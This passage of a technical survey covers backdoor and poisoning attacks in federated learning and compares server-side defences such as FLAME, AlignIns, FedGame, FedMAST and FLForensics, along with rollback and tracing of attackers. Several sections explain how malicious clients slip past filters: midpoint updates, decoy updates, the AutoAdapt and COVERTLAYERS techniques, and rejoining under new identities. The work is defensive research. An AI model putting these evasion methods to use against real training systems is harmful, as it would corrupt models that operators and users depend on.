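With five clients, the server flags only E. When F joins, an honest client with unusual data, it gets the same score as E, so the server flags both. Their updates are also the same length, so measuring length would not help. No cut-off can separate the two clients, because the server has no information that distinguishes them.

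The malicious client can also avoid being flagged by sending (4, 0), the midpoint between A and E. This update scores 0.69 in the group of five and passes with half of the malicious change intact. The client could even send (40, 0), because cosine similarity ignores length. A server that checks only direction therefore has to limit length separately.

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combine a filter on direction with two steps that weaken whatever gets past it. In each round the server does the following:

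1. It computes the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, between every pair of submissions.
2. It runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying close together and leaves the rest as outliers. The smallest group allowed is just over half the clients, so at most one group can form. The server rejects everyone outside it.
3. It finds the median length S of all the updates, including the rejected ones, and shortens any accepted update longer than S to length S. This is called clipping.
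4. It averages the accepted updates and adds random noise with standard deviation λS to each weight of the new model.

With the six clients above, the group must have at least four members, and A to D form it. Earlier defences sorted updates into two groups and discarded the smaller one. This removes honest clients when there is no attack. An attacker can also exploit it by having some clients send random updates as decoys, which may form the smaller group and leave the backdoored updates grouped with the honest ones.

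The noise formula, λ = (1/ε)·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)), comes from differential privacy, a technique for hiding any single record's effect on a result. Smaller privacy parameters ε and δ mean more noise. Nguyen and colleagues prove that enough noise removes a backdoor from a linear model; for deep networks, they rely on experiments. In one experiment, 40 of 100 clients attacked a model that detects intrusions in household devices' traffic. Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level of 0.10, which cut main-task accuracy to 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, a level of 0.01 was enough and accuracy stayed at 100%.

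FLAME also reduced the success rate of a disguised form of model replacement on CIFAR-10 from 81.9% to zero. Against an edge-case backdoor, it cut the success rate from 42.8% to 4.0%, but main-task accuracy fell from 84.3% to 79.3%. These figures measure how the finished model behaves and are of little help in identifying who planted the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues accept that an attacker can make a poisoned update arbitrarily hard to detect, so the filter targets only updates whose direction differs greatly from the rest. An operator should therefore not treat a client as innocent because FLAME accepted its update.

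### Finer measures of direction

A backdoor may change only a small part of a large model, and a single angle computed over the whole update can miss that change. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) proposes AlignIns, which computes two scores for each update. The first is the cosine similarity between the update and the current global model. For the second, the server finds each weight's majority sign, which shows whether most clients raised or lowered that weight. It then takes the 30% of weights that a client changed most and calculates the share whose changes match the majority sign. If a client's three largest changes are +, + and −, and the majority signs for those weights are +, − and −, the share is two thirds.

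The server converts each score x into a number of standard deviations from the median:

z = (x − median) / σ

AlignIns rejects an update if either of its two z-scores is above 1 or below −1, and clips the remaining updates to their median length. If honest scores followed a normal distribution and the two tests were independent, this rule would reject about 53% of honest updates in a round with no attacker, so a single rejection is almost no evidence that a client is malicious. Training can still work despite these rejections, as main-task accuracy on IID CIFAR-10 without an attack was 88.64% with AlignIns and 89.47% with FedAvg.

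The main experiments had 20 clients, four of them malicious. On IID CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate over several attacks was 61.68% under FedAvg and 2.21% under AlignIns. Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to measure each part's contribution. The table gives their results for one attack on non-IID CIFAR-10.

| Steps used | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Agreement of signs only | 94.07% |
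| Similarity to the global model only | 77.58% |
| Both scores | 47.04% |
| Both scores and clipping | 1.70% |

Clipping happens after the server has assigned flags, so it cannot help identify malicious clients in that round, but it provides most of the protection here. With the two scores alone, enough malicious updates evidently get through to keep the backdoor working almost half the time.

Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*, also look at parts of an update. Their method, ARIBA, subtracts the average update from each client's own and splits the result into fragments, such as the weights of one image filter. It then computes each fragment's Mahalanobis distance, a distance from the mean that allows for how much the fragments normally vary. The server counts how many of the most extreme fragments belong to each client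 and drops the clients with the highest counts. The operator has to estimate in advance how many clients are malicious, and the server drops exactly that many. If the estimate is five and only two clients are malicious, the server discards the updates of at least three honest clients.

A poor filter can make a backdoor attack more successful than having no filter. Nguyen and colleagues found that Krum, which accepts the update closest to the others, raised the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 81.9% to 100%. They explain that a filter increases the poisoned share of the average when it removes many honest updates but misses poisoned ones.

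### Consistency over time

FLDetector compares each client with its own past behaviour instead of with other clients. According to Dou and colleagues, the server predicts each client's model from earlier models and flags clients whose actual models differ markedly from the predictions over several rounds. An honest client runs the same training program on the same data each time, so its updates should change predictably as the global model changes, while a client that invents its updates may be less predictable.

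FLDetector looks for departures from the training procedure, but a malicious client can follow that procedure exactly while training on poisoned data. In a model with one weight, for example, each client might move the weight a tenth of the way towards the value that best fits its data in each round. An honest client whose data fit best at 10 sends +0.6 when the global weight is 4 and +0.5 if it then rises to 5. A malicious client whose poisoned data fit best at 2 sends −0.2 and then −0.3. The server can predict the malicious client's updates just as well as the honest client's.

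Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, therefore argue that FLDetector fundamentally cannot detect clients that poison their data and then train normally. They tested it on non-IID data against three attacks:

- **Scaling attack.** The client trains on extra examples with a trigger and the wrong label, then multiplies its update by a chosen factor. Jia and colleagues set the factor to 1, so the updates were not enlarged at all and the clients were simply following the protocol on poisoned data.
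- **"A little is enough".** The client uses the same poisoned examples but solves an optimisation problem to craft its update.
- **Edge-case attack.** The client adds rare examples with the wrong label and trains normally.

The results for CIFAR-10, with 100 clients of which 20 were malicious, were very poor.

| Attack | Clients classified correctly | Honest clients flagged | Malicious clients caught |
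| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling, factor 1 | 40% | 43 of 80 | 3 of 20 |
| A little is enough | 0% | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| Edge-case | 16% | 64 of 80 | 0 of 20 |

Under the scaling attack, 43 of the 46 clients that FLDetector flagged were honest. Under the "a little is enough" attack, it misclassified every client, so excluding the clients it flagged would have left only the attackers. Jia and colleagues attribute the failures to the non-IID data. FLDetector flags clients whose updates are harder to predict, so the second result also suggests that the crafted updates were more predictable than the honest ones.

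FLDetector did much better on easier data. Under the same scaling attack, again without enlarged updates, it classified 96% of clients correctly on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 87% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Poisoned data can therefore make a client's updates less predictable, though FLDetector's reasoning does not guarantee this. On both datasets, however, the "a little is enough" attack again made it misclassify every client.

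Even when a method like this works, it needs several rounds of updates before it can flag any clients, and the backdoor may already be in the global model by then.

### How a client's model treats test data

A server can also rebuild a full model from each update, run it on test data and compare the outputs. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares models by the distances between their outputs for the same set of examples. One model may give similar outputs for cars and trucks, and very different outputs for birds. If a backdoor in another client's model makes its outputs for some cars more like those for birds, the pattern of distances changes, even if the model still labels every ordinary test picture correctly.

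The server needs a small set of clean, labelled test data. It then works as follows:

1. It picks 100 examples from each class and records every client model's output for each of them. With ten classes, that is 1,000 outputs per model.
2. For each model, it computes the cosine distance between every pair of outputs. The resulting table is the model's representational dissimilarity matrix, and for 1,000 examples it contains 499,500 different pairs.
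3. It compares two clients by taking one minus the correlation between their matrices. Clients that separate the same pairs of examples get a small distance.
4. It computes each client's local outlier factor, the measure that BaFFLe's validators use, from these distances. A client in a dense group of similar clients scores about 1. The server flags clients that score above a threshold, typically 1.5.
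5. It removes the flagged clients, recomputes the scores for the rest, and repeats until nobody exceeds the threshold.

The repetition matters when there are several attackers, because malicious clients can be each other's neighbours and so look less isolated. Once the server removes the most obvious ones, the rest have mainly honest neighbours and their scores rise.

Sometimes the remaining attackers still score below the threshold of 1.5. The server then looks at clients whose average distance from the others is above the mean. If these clients are farther away than a fixed bound, it lowers the threshold to their mean score and runs the loop again. Zhang and colleagues set this bound from distances between honest clients in the first rounds of training. They assume that attackers usually wait until later, so a client that attacked from the beginning might be able to inflate the bound.

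In simulations with ten clients, of whom up to four were malicious, the method had an average false positive rate of 1.6% and a false negative rate of 0.6% on non-IID data. These error rates are low, but the conditions were favourable. The data came from a Dirichlet split with α = 0.9, which is fairly even. In the image experiments, the attackers also trained for twice as many passes over their data as honest clients, which may have helped the server tell them apart. With strongly non-IID data, honest clients may not form a dense group, and repeated removal could exclude the unusual ones one after another.

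Zhang and colleagues also attacked BaFFLe in consecutive rounds, which its designers had not tested. With four of the ten clients malicious, the backdoor succeeded more than 45% of the time on average. However, they ran BaFFLe with a history of ten models, a setting that had also worked badly on FEMNIST in its designers' tests. Zhang and colleagues' own method kept attack success below 5% in the same experiments.

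An attacker who knows the method could poison less data so that the model's outputs look more ordinary. Zhang and colleagues argue that the backdoor would then have a negligible effect on the global model. This is plausible for a single weak update, but they did not test it, and many weak updates might add up over time.

### Planting a harmless backdoor

In BackdoorIndicator, the server plants a harmless pseudo-backdoor in the global model before sending it out. It does this by training the model to give chosen labels to some out-of-distribution pictures, which are unrelated to the task. According to *Coward* (2025), which proposes a different probe, BackdoorIndicator relies on the fact that a later backdoor can preserve an earlier one with the same target label. A client that plants a backdoor may therefore preserve the server's pseudo-backdoor in its model.

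When the clients return their models, the server runs each one on the out-of-distribution pictures and calculates its accuracy separately for each planted label. If the accuracy for any label exceeds a threshold, the server flags the client as a suspect and treats that label as the attacker's probable target. The test needs no data from the clients' own domain.

The weakness of this method is that neural networks tend to assign unfamiliar pictures to arbitrary classes with high confidence. Suppose the server has planted the label "truck" on 100 pictures of unrelated objects. An honest client's model might call 80 of them trucks because it puts most unfamiliar pictures in that class, and the server would mistake this for a preserved pseudo-backdoor. *Coward* also reports that planting random labels makes this bias towards one class worse.

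Detection accuracy can also change during training. *TrojanDam* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who took part continuously throughout training. BackdoorIndicator missed many of the early malicious updates, and the backdoor's success rate reached 40% before detection became stable. FreqFed, another filtering method, caught about 80% of malicious updates in the first 100 rounds, but the ones it missed gradually changed the global model, and later poisoned updates became harder to distinguish from honest ones. A test that lasts only a few rounds would miss both failures.

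### Testing clients with a reconstructed trigger

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *FedGame*, had the server search for the trigger and then test each client's model with it. (The lead author, Jinyuan Jia, is not the Yuqi Jia who led the tests of FLDetector.) The method has four steps:

1. The server averages all the updates as usual to make a temporary model, which it does not send out. If there is an attack, this model should contain the backdoor.
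2. It reconstructs a trigger and a target class from the temporary model, by default with Neural Cleanse.
3. It adds the trigger to its own clean pictures and runs each client's model on them. The client's genuine score, pₖ, is one minus the share of pictures that its model assigns to the target class.
4. It computes the real global model with these scores as weights:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · (Σₖ pₖ Δₖ) / (Σₖ pₖ)

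Suppose six of ten clients are malicious. Their models assign 97% of the triggered pictures to the target class, which gives each a score of 0.03. The four honest clients' models assign 10% to it and score 0.90 each. The malicious clients then have 0.18 of a total weight of 3.78, or about 5%, instead of the 60% they would have in a plain average. In the experiments, the malicious clients' scores fell almost to zero after a few rounds.

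FedGame can cope with a malicious majority because it does not use the majority's behaviour as its standard. With six of ten clients malicious, it limited the success of an enlarged-update attack on non-IID CIFAR-10 to 11.76%, compared with 9.67% for a model trained without an attack. On MNIST it still worked when 80% of clients were malicious. The server's pictures did not have to come from the same domain. Attack success was 12.03% when the server used traffic signs instead of CIFAR-10 pictures. However, accuracy fell from 80.25% without an attack or defence to 73.88%.

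The attackers in these experiments adapted to the defence. Each malicious client tried to poison as much of its data as possible while keeping a high genuine score, which more poison tends to lower. It set aside a tenth of its data, trained models with different shares of poisoned examples, estimated the score each would receive, and picked the share with the best combination of score and amount of poison. It could also adjust the trigger's pattern. Jinyuan Jia and colleagues treat this contest as a minimax game, in which each side chooses its best response to the other. They prove a limit on how far an attack can move the global model, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss (one with a single lowest point), which deep networks do not have.

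In the experiments, the attackers always used a patch in a fixed place, which suits Neural Cleanse. A client could evade the search by using a trigger such as an airline's livery. The server would then test clients with the wrong trigger, and a backdoored model might score as well as an honest one. An honest client whose data came mostly from the supposed target class could get a low score, since its model would favour that class anyway. The search also has to run in every round, which could be slow for models with many classes.

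### Comparing the results

The papers that propose FLAME, AlignIns, representational dissimilarity analysis and FedGame each report that their own method beats its rivals, so tests by other researchers are especially useful. *FedDLAD* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) tested FLAME with 50 clients, ten of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, FLAME kept the attack's success rate to 0.9% when the data were IID. When the data were non-IID, the rate was 16.0% with a Dirichlet parameter of α = 1 and 78.3% with α = 0.5, not far below the 85.4% that the attack achieved against FedAvg. On MNIST, the rate was higher with α = 1 (99.2%) than with α = 0.5 (22.6%), so an operator cannot predict how well FLAME will work from α alone.

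Ding and colleagues also stand to gain from such results, because they propose FedDLAD as an alternative. Test conditions can also favour one method. In FedGame's main tests, 60% of clients were malicious, but several of the defences it beat assume that most clients are honest. Those tests support using FedGame when most clients may be malicious, but they do not show that it is better when most are honest.

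Most of these papers measure the global model's attack success rate, which is the right measure for protecting the model. But an operator who wants to act against clients needs to know how many honest clients the method flags. Papers that report this can still be hard to compare. FLAME's "true positive rate" is the share of flagged models that are malicious, whereas the term usually means the share of malicious models that are flagged. If a method flags only one of ten attackers and no honest clients, its true positive rate is 100% by FLAME's definition and 10% by the usual one.

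FedDLAD tries to repair wrongful rejections within the same round. After sorting clients into trusted and untrusted groups, the server checks each weight separately and reverses the sign of values far outside the usual range. It then readmits untrusted clients whose altered updates point in roughly the same direction as the trusted average. This "pardon" raised main-task accuracy on non-IID data by 1.3 percentage points on average. In the six-client example, a conventional outlier range of 1.5 times the interquartile range would turn E's (4, −3) into (4, 3) and F's (−3, 4) into (3, 4). The server could then readmit both clients without the malicious change, but it would also lose everything unusual that F had learned, because F's update would now be identical to B's.

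Few of the results come from attackers who had designed their updates around the particular defence.

| Method | Tests against attackers who adapted to it |
| --- | --- |
| FLAME | Nguyen and colleagues tested such attackers and report that FLAME resisted them |
| AlignIns | Xu and colleagues tested tailored attacks but treated them as outside their main scope |
| FLDetector | Yuqi Jia and colleagues used existing attacks, which were often enough to defeat it |
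| Representational dissimilarity | Zhang and colleagues discussed such an attacker but did not test one |
| BackdoorIndicator | Dai and colleagues tested a persistent attacker, who succeeded early in training |
| FedGame | Jinyuan Jia and colleagues let attackers adjust the share of poisoned data and the trigger pattern |

The designers of a defence also choose the adaptive attacks they test it against, and a real attacker may find a better one. Dai and colleagues describe a general technique called AutoAdapt. The attacker trains several clean models, calculates the scores a known defence would give them, and then trains the backdoored model to score within the same range. To do this, the attacker must be able to estimate the defence's score, which is easiest when the formula is published and the attacker has realistic data. Secret test data may make the estimate less accurate, but a malicious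 client can often substitute its own data, as the attackers in the FedGame experiments did.

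## Stopping the spread: rejecting rounds, dropping updates and rolling back

When an alarm goes off, the operator rarely knows which clients caused it, or whether there was an attack at all, so the first response should be quick and easy to undo. The server can keep the previous global model, leave suspect updates out of the average, replace parts of those updates, switch to an averaging rule that resists outliers, or restore a model it saved earlier. None of these steps bars a client, and the server can reverse most of them after a false alarm if it keeps copies of whatever it sets aside.

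With secure aggregation, the server can only keep the previous model or restore an older one, because the other steps require access to individual updates.

### Keeping the previous model

If BaFFLe's validators reject a model, the server starts the next round from the last one it accepted, so a false alarm wastes one round of work. Andreina and colleagues warn that false alarms could delay training in its early stages, when they are more likely.

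Rejecting whole rounds suits an attack that happens once or twice, but repeated attacks can slow training severely even if no backdoor gets through. Suppose ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten clients at random each round. About 67% of rounds will then include at least one malicious client. If all of them attack whenever they can and the validators catch every poisoned model, the server will discard about two thirds of its rounds and training will take about three times as long.

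To send fewer messages, Andreina and colleagues had the clients that train in one round vote on the model from the round before. By the time they vote, the suspect model has reached ten more clients, and those who approve of it start training on it immediately. If the others outvote them, the server has to discard this work too, so a false alarm can waste two rounds of training.

### Dropping flagged updates

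Dropping only the suspicious updates lets a round continue, and a false alarm discards only a few honest contributions. The bigger danger is that a filter drops honest updates instead of malicious ones and strengthens the attack, as with Krum.

Dao and colleagues found another case of this when they tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 with a fixed trigger. In rounds with malicious clients, FLAME caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates, and 4.1% of the updates it removed were malicious. The attack success rate was 84.2%, compared with 58.2% under FedAvg.

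In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) got very different results from the same defence. FLAME caught almost every malicious client but wrongly flagged about 32% of honest ones. Their federation had 20 clients, all of which took part in every round, and the four malicious clients made five training passes over their data while honest clients made two. Dao and colleagues drew ten clients at random from 100, so the number of attackers varied from round to round. A filter's published error rates may not hold in a different federation.

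If the operator has a working trigger, the server can check the filter by averaging the updates with and without the flagged ones and testing both models on triggered inputs. If the attack success rate is no lower without the flagged updates, the filter has probably removed the wrong clients.

### Replacing parts of suspect updates

FedSurrogate, the defence that Abacha and colleagues propose, keeps part of each suspect update instead of dropping it. It assumes that a backdoor changes some layers of the network much more than others. In each round, the server does the following:

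1. It measures how much the clients' updates disagree in direction in each layer, using the average cosine distance between pairs of clients. It selects the five layers with the most disagreement.
2. It groups the clients by their updates to these layers. The largest group, which must contain more than half the clients, is trusted, and the rest are suspects.
3. It computes another score, which builds up over many rounds, and uses it to move some clients between the two groups.
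4. For each remaining suspect, it finds the trusted client with the most similar update and copies the five selected layers from that client. The suspect's other layers stay as they are.
5. It averages the results. Trusted updates have a weight of 1, updates from readmitted suspects 0.7 and patched updates 0.3.

Suppose 15 of 20 clients are trusted, one is readmitted and four have their updates patched. The weights add up to 15 + 0.7 + 4 × 0.3 = 16.9. Each patched update makes up 1.8% of the average, compared with 5% if all clients counted equally. An honest client flagged by mistake loses all its influence on the five layers and nearly two thirds of its influence on the others, which is less than it would lose if the server dropped its whole update.

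If the server trusts a malicious client and copies layers from it, the method gives those poisoned layers a weight of 1.3 instead of 1. Malicious clients that the server correctly flags also keep some influence through their other layers.

Abacha and colleagues tested three attacks on non-IID data (α = 0.5), with four malicious clients out of 20. The table gives the range of false positive rates across the attacks.

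| Dataset | FedSurrogate | FLAME | AlignIns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1.1–1.2% | 31.9–32.0% | 27.8–49.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.1–1.2% | 31.4–31.5% | 56.2–58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2–9.1% | 31.9% | 40.3–42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.3–7.9% | 31.9% | 6.2–28.9% |

FedSurrogate also kept the attack success rate below 2.1% in all these tests. Its average main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.65%, compared with 90.05% for FedAvg and 83.30% for FLAME, which also adds noise to the model.

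An attack that poisoned only the most important layers raised the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 16.4%, but the backdoor still failed. The defence became much less effective as the share of malicious clients grew. The attack success rate rose from 15.3% with 40% of clients malicious to 74.9% with 45%, even though honest clients were still in the majority.

The replacement step's contribution is less clear. Abacha and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and found that readmitting suspects gave the largest gain in accuracy, 1.56 percentage points, so replacing layers must add less than that. Their description of the score in step 3 is also inconsistent. They write that honest clients should score high, but their procedure removes trusted clients with unusually high scores and readmits suspects with low ones. Anyone implementing the method should check the published code first.

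### Switching to the median or trimmed mean

The server can also change how it combines client updates, without deciding which clients are suspects. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses two rules that treat each model weight separately. The median takes the middle of the values that clients sent for that weight. The trimmed mean removes a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

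Suppose seven clients send these changes for one weight, and the last one is malicious:

1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 24

The ordinary mean is 6, twice what it would be without the attacker. The median is 3. If the server removes one value from each end, the trimmed mean is (2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3.4.

If the attacker sends 6 instead of 24, the ordinary mean falls to 3.43, but the trimmed mean is still 3.4, so trimming gives almost no protection. The median is still 3 here, but in other cases a malicious value can shift it towards a neighbouring honest value, and such shifts can add up over many weights and rounds.

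A false alarm mostly harms the clients with unusual data. For example, a weight might help the model recognise something only two of seven clients have seen. If the clients send updates of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 7 and 7 for that weight, the mean is 2 but the median is 0, so the model learns nothing from those two clients through this weight while the server uses the median.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* proves limits on the error that attackers can cause. For the trimmed mean, the limit is of this order, ignoring logarithmic factors:

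p / √n + 1 / √(nm)

Here p is the share of malicious machines, m is the number of machines and n is the number of examples on each. Adding machines shrinks the second term but not the first, so attackers who make up a fixed share keep some influence however many machines join. The result concerns errors in the whole model, and a backdoor may need only a small error. Andreina and colleagues add that such rules depend on clients having similar data.

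Dao and colleagues tested both rules against two attacks that used a fixed trigger. In the repeated attack, malicious clients poisoned their data and sent updates without enlarging them. In the single attack, all the malicious clients took part in one round and enlarged their updates. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | FedAvg | Median | Trimmed mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, repeated | 58.2% | 59.5% | 82.6% |
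| CIFAR-10, single | 99.4% | 49.8% | 0.8% |
| FEMNIST, repeated | 65.2% | 26.4% | 85.6% |
| FEMNIST, single | 87.6% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The trimmed mean worked very well against enlarged updates but was worse than no defence against the repeated attack. The median did not help against the repeated attack on CIFAR-10, but it did on FEMNIST. The median is therefore the better choice for an operator who does not know which kind of attack is happening, although neither rule is reliable.

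The rules did help the model recover on CIFAR-10. After the repeated attack stopped, the attack success rate stayed above 50% for 263 rounds under FedAvg, but for only six under the median and 20 under the trimmed mean. With FedAvg, a higher server learning rate made the backdoor take hold faster but also made it fade faster once the attack ended.

In all these tests, the server had used its rule for some time before the attack began. The tests do not show what happens if an operator switches to a new rule after an alarm, when the backdoor is already in the model. The new rule would limit further malicious updates but would not remove the effect of earlier ones.

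### How FedMAST combines these steps

FedMAST, the defence that scores updates on several kinds of evidence, shows how a server could choose among these responses automatically. In each round it works roughly as follows:

1. It calculates 22 statistics for each update, such as its length, its direction and how much of the change is in the final layers. From these it derives three main scores. One compares the update with others in the round. Another checks whether pairs of statistics that normally go together still do. The last compares the update with those the server accepted in the past.
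2. It sets a cut-off for each score, based on the median and typical spread of the clients' scores. It flags an update that exceeds at least two of the three cut-offs. An honest client with unusual data may exceed one and still pass.
3. It separately tracks slow changes in each client's updates over time. Once a client has appeared five times, a high score on this test is enough to flag it.
4. It forms a group of accepted updates, normally by leaving out the flagged ones, and compares this group with groups accepted earlier. If the pattern of changes across the network has drifted too far, it selects a new group, starting with the updates closest to the historical norm. It does the same if the accepted updates are much further from the norm than the rejected ones, since it may have kept the attackers and rejected the honest clients.
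5. If nothing in the round looks suspicious, it combines the accepted updates with FedAvg. Otherwise it uses their median. If fewer than three updates remain in a suspicious round, it keeps the previous model.
6. It adds low-scoring updates from reliable rounds to its history. After a suspicious round, it leaves the history unchanged.

Without the freeze in step 6, an attacker could gradually change what counts as normal. Suppose accepted updates usually have a length of about 10 and the server flags anything above 13. If malicious clients repeatedly sent updates of length 12.9, the average might rise to 12 and the cut-off to 15. But honest updates also change as training progresses, so a frozen history could cause more false alarms.

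In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, Subramanian and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 1.51% across six attacks and an average main-task accuracy of 94.84%. When they tested the trimmed mean against two of these attacks, the backdoor succeeded 86% and 94% of the time in the last 100 rounds. In those two tests, only one of the ten clients in each round was malicious, and the server removed the two highest and two lowest values for every weight.

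FedMAST's server used the median in 56% to 100% of the rounds in which attackers were active, depending on the attack. One reason is the cut-off for slow changes, which is normally set so that about 15% of clients exceed it. A single client above the cut-off makes the whole round suspicious. If 15% of clients were above it and the server picked ten at random, 80% of rounds would be suspicious even without an attack. Operators should therefore not treat a suspicious round by itself as a sign of an attack.

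False positives are also a serious problem. FedMAST rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates, depending on the attack, and a third of these mistakes involved just five groups of client data.

Subramanian and colleagues also designed an attack, COVERTLAYERS, that takes account of how FedMAST works. The attacker trains several clean models to learn what honest updates look like. It then plants the backdoor in the layers that matter most, adds noise to the others, and adjusts the update's length and direction towards those of an honest one. The results over 200 rounds were:

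| Defence | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 100.00% |
| MultiKrum | 99.67% |
| AlignIns | 99.53% |
| FLAME | 32.84% |
| FedMAST | 1.53% |

FedMAST's result is impressive, but the same researchers designed both the attack and the defence. The attack was meant to evade the defence's scores, yet at least 99.8% of the malicious updates exceeded the cut-off on each of the three main ones. A better attacker would keep adjusting the update until it stayed within the cut-off on at least two of them.

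The main scores each caught less than 2% of the updates from an existing attack that aligns each layer of its update with honest ones, but the test for slow changes caught 89%. When the researchers switched that test off, the attack success rate rose to 24%, so the defence against this attack depended on that one test and not on agreement between several.

That test follows each client over time, so FedMAST needs stable client identifiers. An attacker who can rejoin under new names could avoid the test, but Subramanian and colleagues did not try this attack. Their main experiments also started with a record of 50 attack-free rounds, which an operator responding to a real alarm may not have. In one experiment without such a record, a malicious client attacked from the first round. FedMAST accepted its first two updates, which raised the attack success rate to about 20%, and then rejected the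 other 98.

### Rolling back to an earlier model

The steps so far protect new rounds. If the backdoor is already in the global model, the server can restore a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier. But Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that the round in which the attack started is usually unknown, so it may be unclear which checkpoints are clean.

In an invented example, an attack begins in round 430 and grows slowly until an alarm in round 850. The table shows the attack success rate of each checkpoint and measures of how far honest and malicious clients have moved the model in total.

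| Checkpoint | Attack success rate | Honest influence | Malicious influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 400 | 2% | 50 | 0 |
| Round 500 | 3% | 60 | 7 |
| Round 600 | 8% | 70 | 17 |
| Round 700 | 45% | 80 | 30 |
| Round 800 | 90% | 90 | 44 |

An operator who does not know the trigger has none of these figures. Even an operator who knows it could easily choose the checkpoint from round 500, because a clean model also gives the attacker's chosen answer occasionally, so an attack success rate of 3% looks normal. But that checkpoint already contains 70 rounds of malicious training, and the backdoor may return quickly if the attackers are still taking part.

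The model from round 400 is safe, but restoring it discards 450 rounds of training. If the alarm turns out to be false and the server kept a copy of the newer model, it can go back to that copy and lose only the time spent training from the old one.

Once the operator knows which clients were malicious, they can choose a checkpoint more systematically with Crab, a method that Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*. Crab uses stored updates to estimate how much the honest and malicious clients influenced the model up to each checkpoint. It then picks the latest checkpoint at which the malicious influence is no more than a fixed fraction of the honest influence. If the fraction is 0.3, the limit in round 600 of the example is 0.3 × 70 = 21, and the malicious influence of 17 is below it. In round 700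 the malicious influence is 30, which exceeds the limit of 24. Crab would therefore choose round 600, although the model already contains part of the backdoor by then.

Jiang and colleagues accept such contamination because the server retrains the model afterwards with only the honest clients. In their 40-round experiments, Crab discarded most of the training, going back to rounds 5 to 7 when few clients were malicious and to rounds 2 or 3 when half were. Raising the fraction from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the recovered model's accuracy only from 81.33% to 80.48%. At 0.9, accuracy dropped noticeably because Crab chose models that attackers had already poisoned.

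Crab saves storage by keeping only updates from rounds in which the model changed most and from clients whose updates were closest in direction to the average. It may therefore have no record of a malicious client in some rounds, and it counts that client's influence in those rounds as zero. Jiang and colleagues argue that the client had little effect on the model in those rounds. This is reasonable for overall accuracy but less convincing for a backdoor, which may depend on small changes in an unusual direction.

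Complete records can take up a lot of space. With the 10 MB models from the BaFFLe experiments, saving the global model after each of 1,000 rounds takes about 10 GB. Saving ten client updates per round as well takes another 100 GB. An operator without room for the client updates could save only the global models, which are enough for a rollback.

The server should also roll back any records its defences rely on. If it restores the model from round 400 but keeps a FedMAST history that includes updates from rounds 430 to 850, its baseline for a normal update may still reflect the attack. It also needs protection against the same clients planting the backdoor again. Until those clients are identified, it can pause training or combine updates by taking their median.

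### Withdrawing a model from users

A rollback on the server does not change the copies of a model already on people's phones, so each phone has to download a replacement. If the model runs on the operator's own computers instead, the operator can replace it for everyone at once.

Suppose ten million phones have the backdoored model and, each day, 30% of those that still have it connect and replace it. After a week, about 820,000 phones, or 8%, will still have it. The operator can act faster if the app includes a remote switch that turns off the feature or returns to an older model stored on the phone. Developers have to build in this switch beforehand, and it can't reach a phone that is offline.

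Hospitals and banks are easier to contact, but they may have to retest systems that use the model before changing them. They may also need to review decisions the model has already influenced. Knowing the backdoor's trigger helps them find the cases to check first.

A false alarm leaves users with an older, possibly less accurate model, or without the feature, until the operator restores the newer version. This is a minor inconvenience if the model suggests words on a keyboard, but if it helps doctors read scans, the older version's extra mistakes could harm more patients than the suspected backdoor would. Before withdrawing such a model, the operator should compare the two versions on recent cases and ask the hospitals whether doctors can check the affected scans in the meantime.

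## Tracing the attackers after the event, or when updates are hidden

A user may report a backdoor months after training has ended, when the server can no longer drop suspect updates. If the server kept those updates, it may still be able to work out which clients planted the backdoor. FLForensics, which Yuqi Jia and colleagues propose in the same paper that tested FLDetector, does this from a single misclassified input. It requires each client's individual updates, so it cannot be used with ordinary secure aggregation, which hides them and leaves the operator with weaker evidence.

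### Scoring clients by their influence on one mistake

In FLForensics, the server stores the global model and the clients' updates at regular intervals during training. Suppose the finished model labels a picture of a car as "bird", and the operator suspects a backdoor. The model's loss on this picture for that label is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to "bird". The loss is 4.6 if p is 1% and 0.1 if p is 90%. FLForensics estimates how much each client contributed to lowering this loss during training.

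When a model's weights change slightly, the change in the loss is roughly the gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

ℓ(wₜ₊₁) ≈ ℓ(wₜ) + ∇ℓ(wₜ) · (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)

Here ℓ(wₜ) is the loss at the start of round t. The gradient ∇ℓ(wₜ) lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Adding this up over all the rounds makes the intermediate losses cancel, which leaves the total fall in the loss:

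ℓ(first model) − ℓ(final model) ≈ −Σₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ) · (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)

To score one client, the method treats each round as if that client had been the only one taking part. The model would then have moved by ηₜ · Δₖₜ, the server's learning rate times client k's update. This gives the client's influence score:

sₖ = −Σₜ ηₜ · ∇ℓ(wₜ) · Δₖₜ

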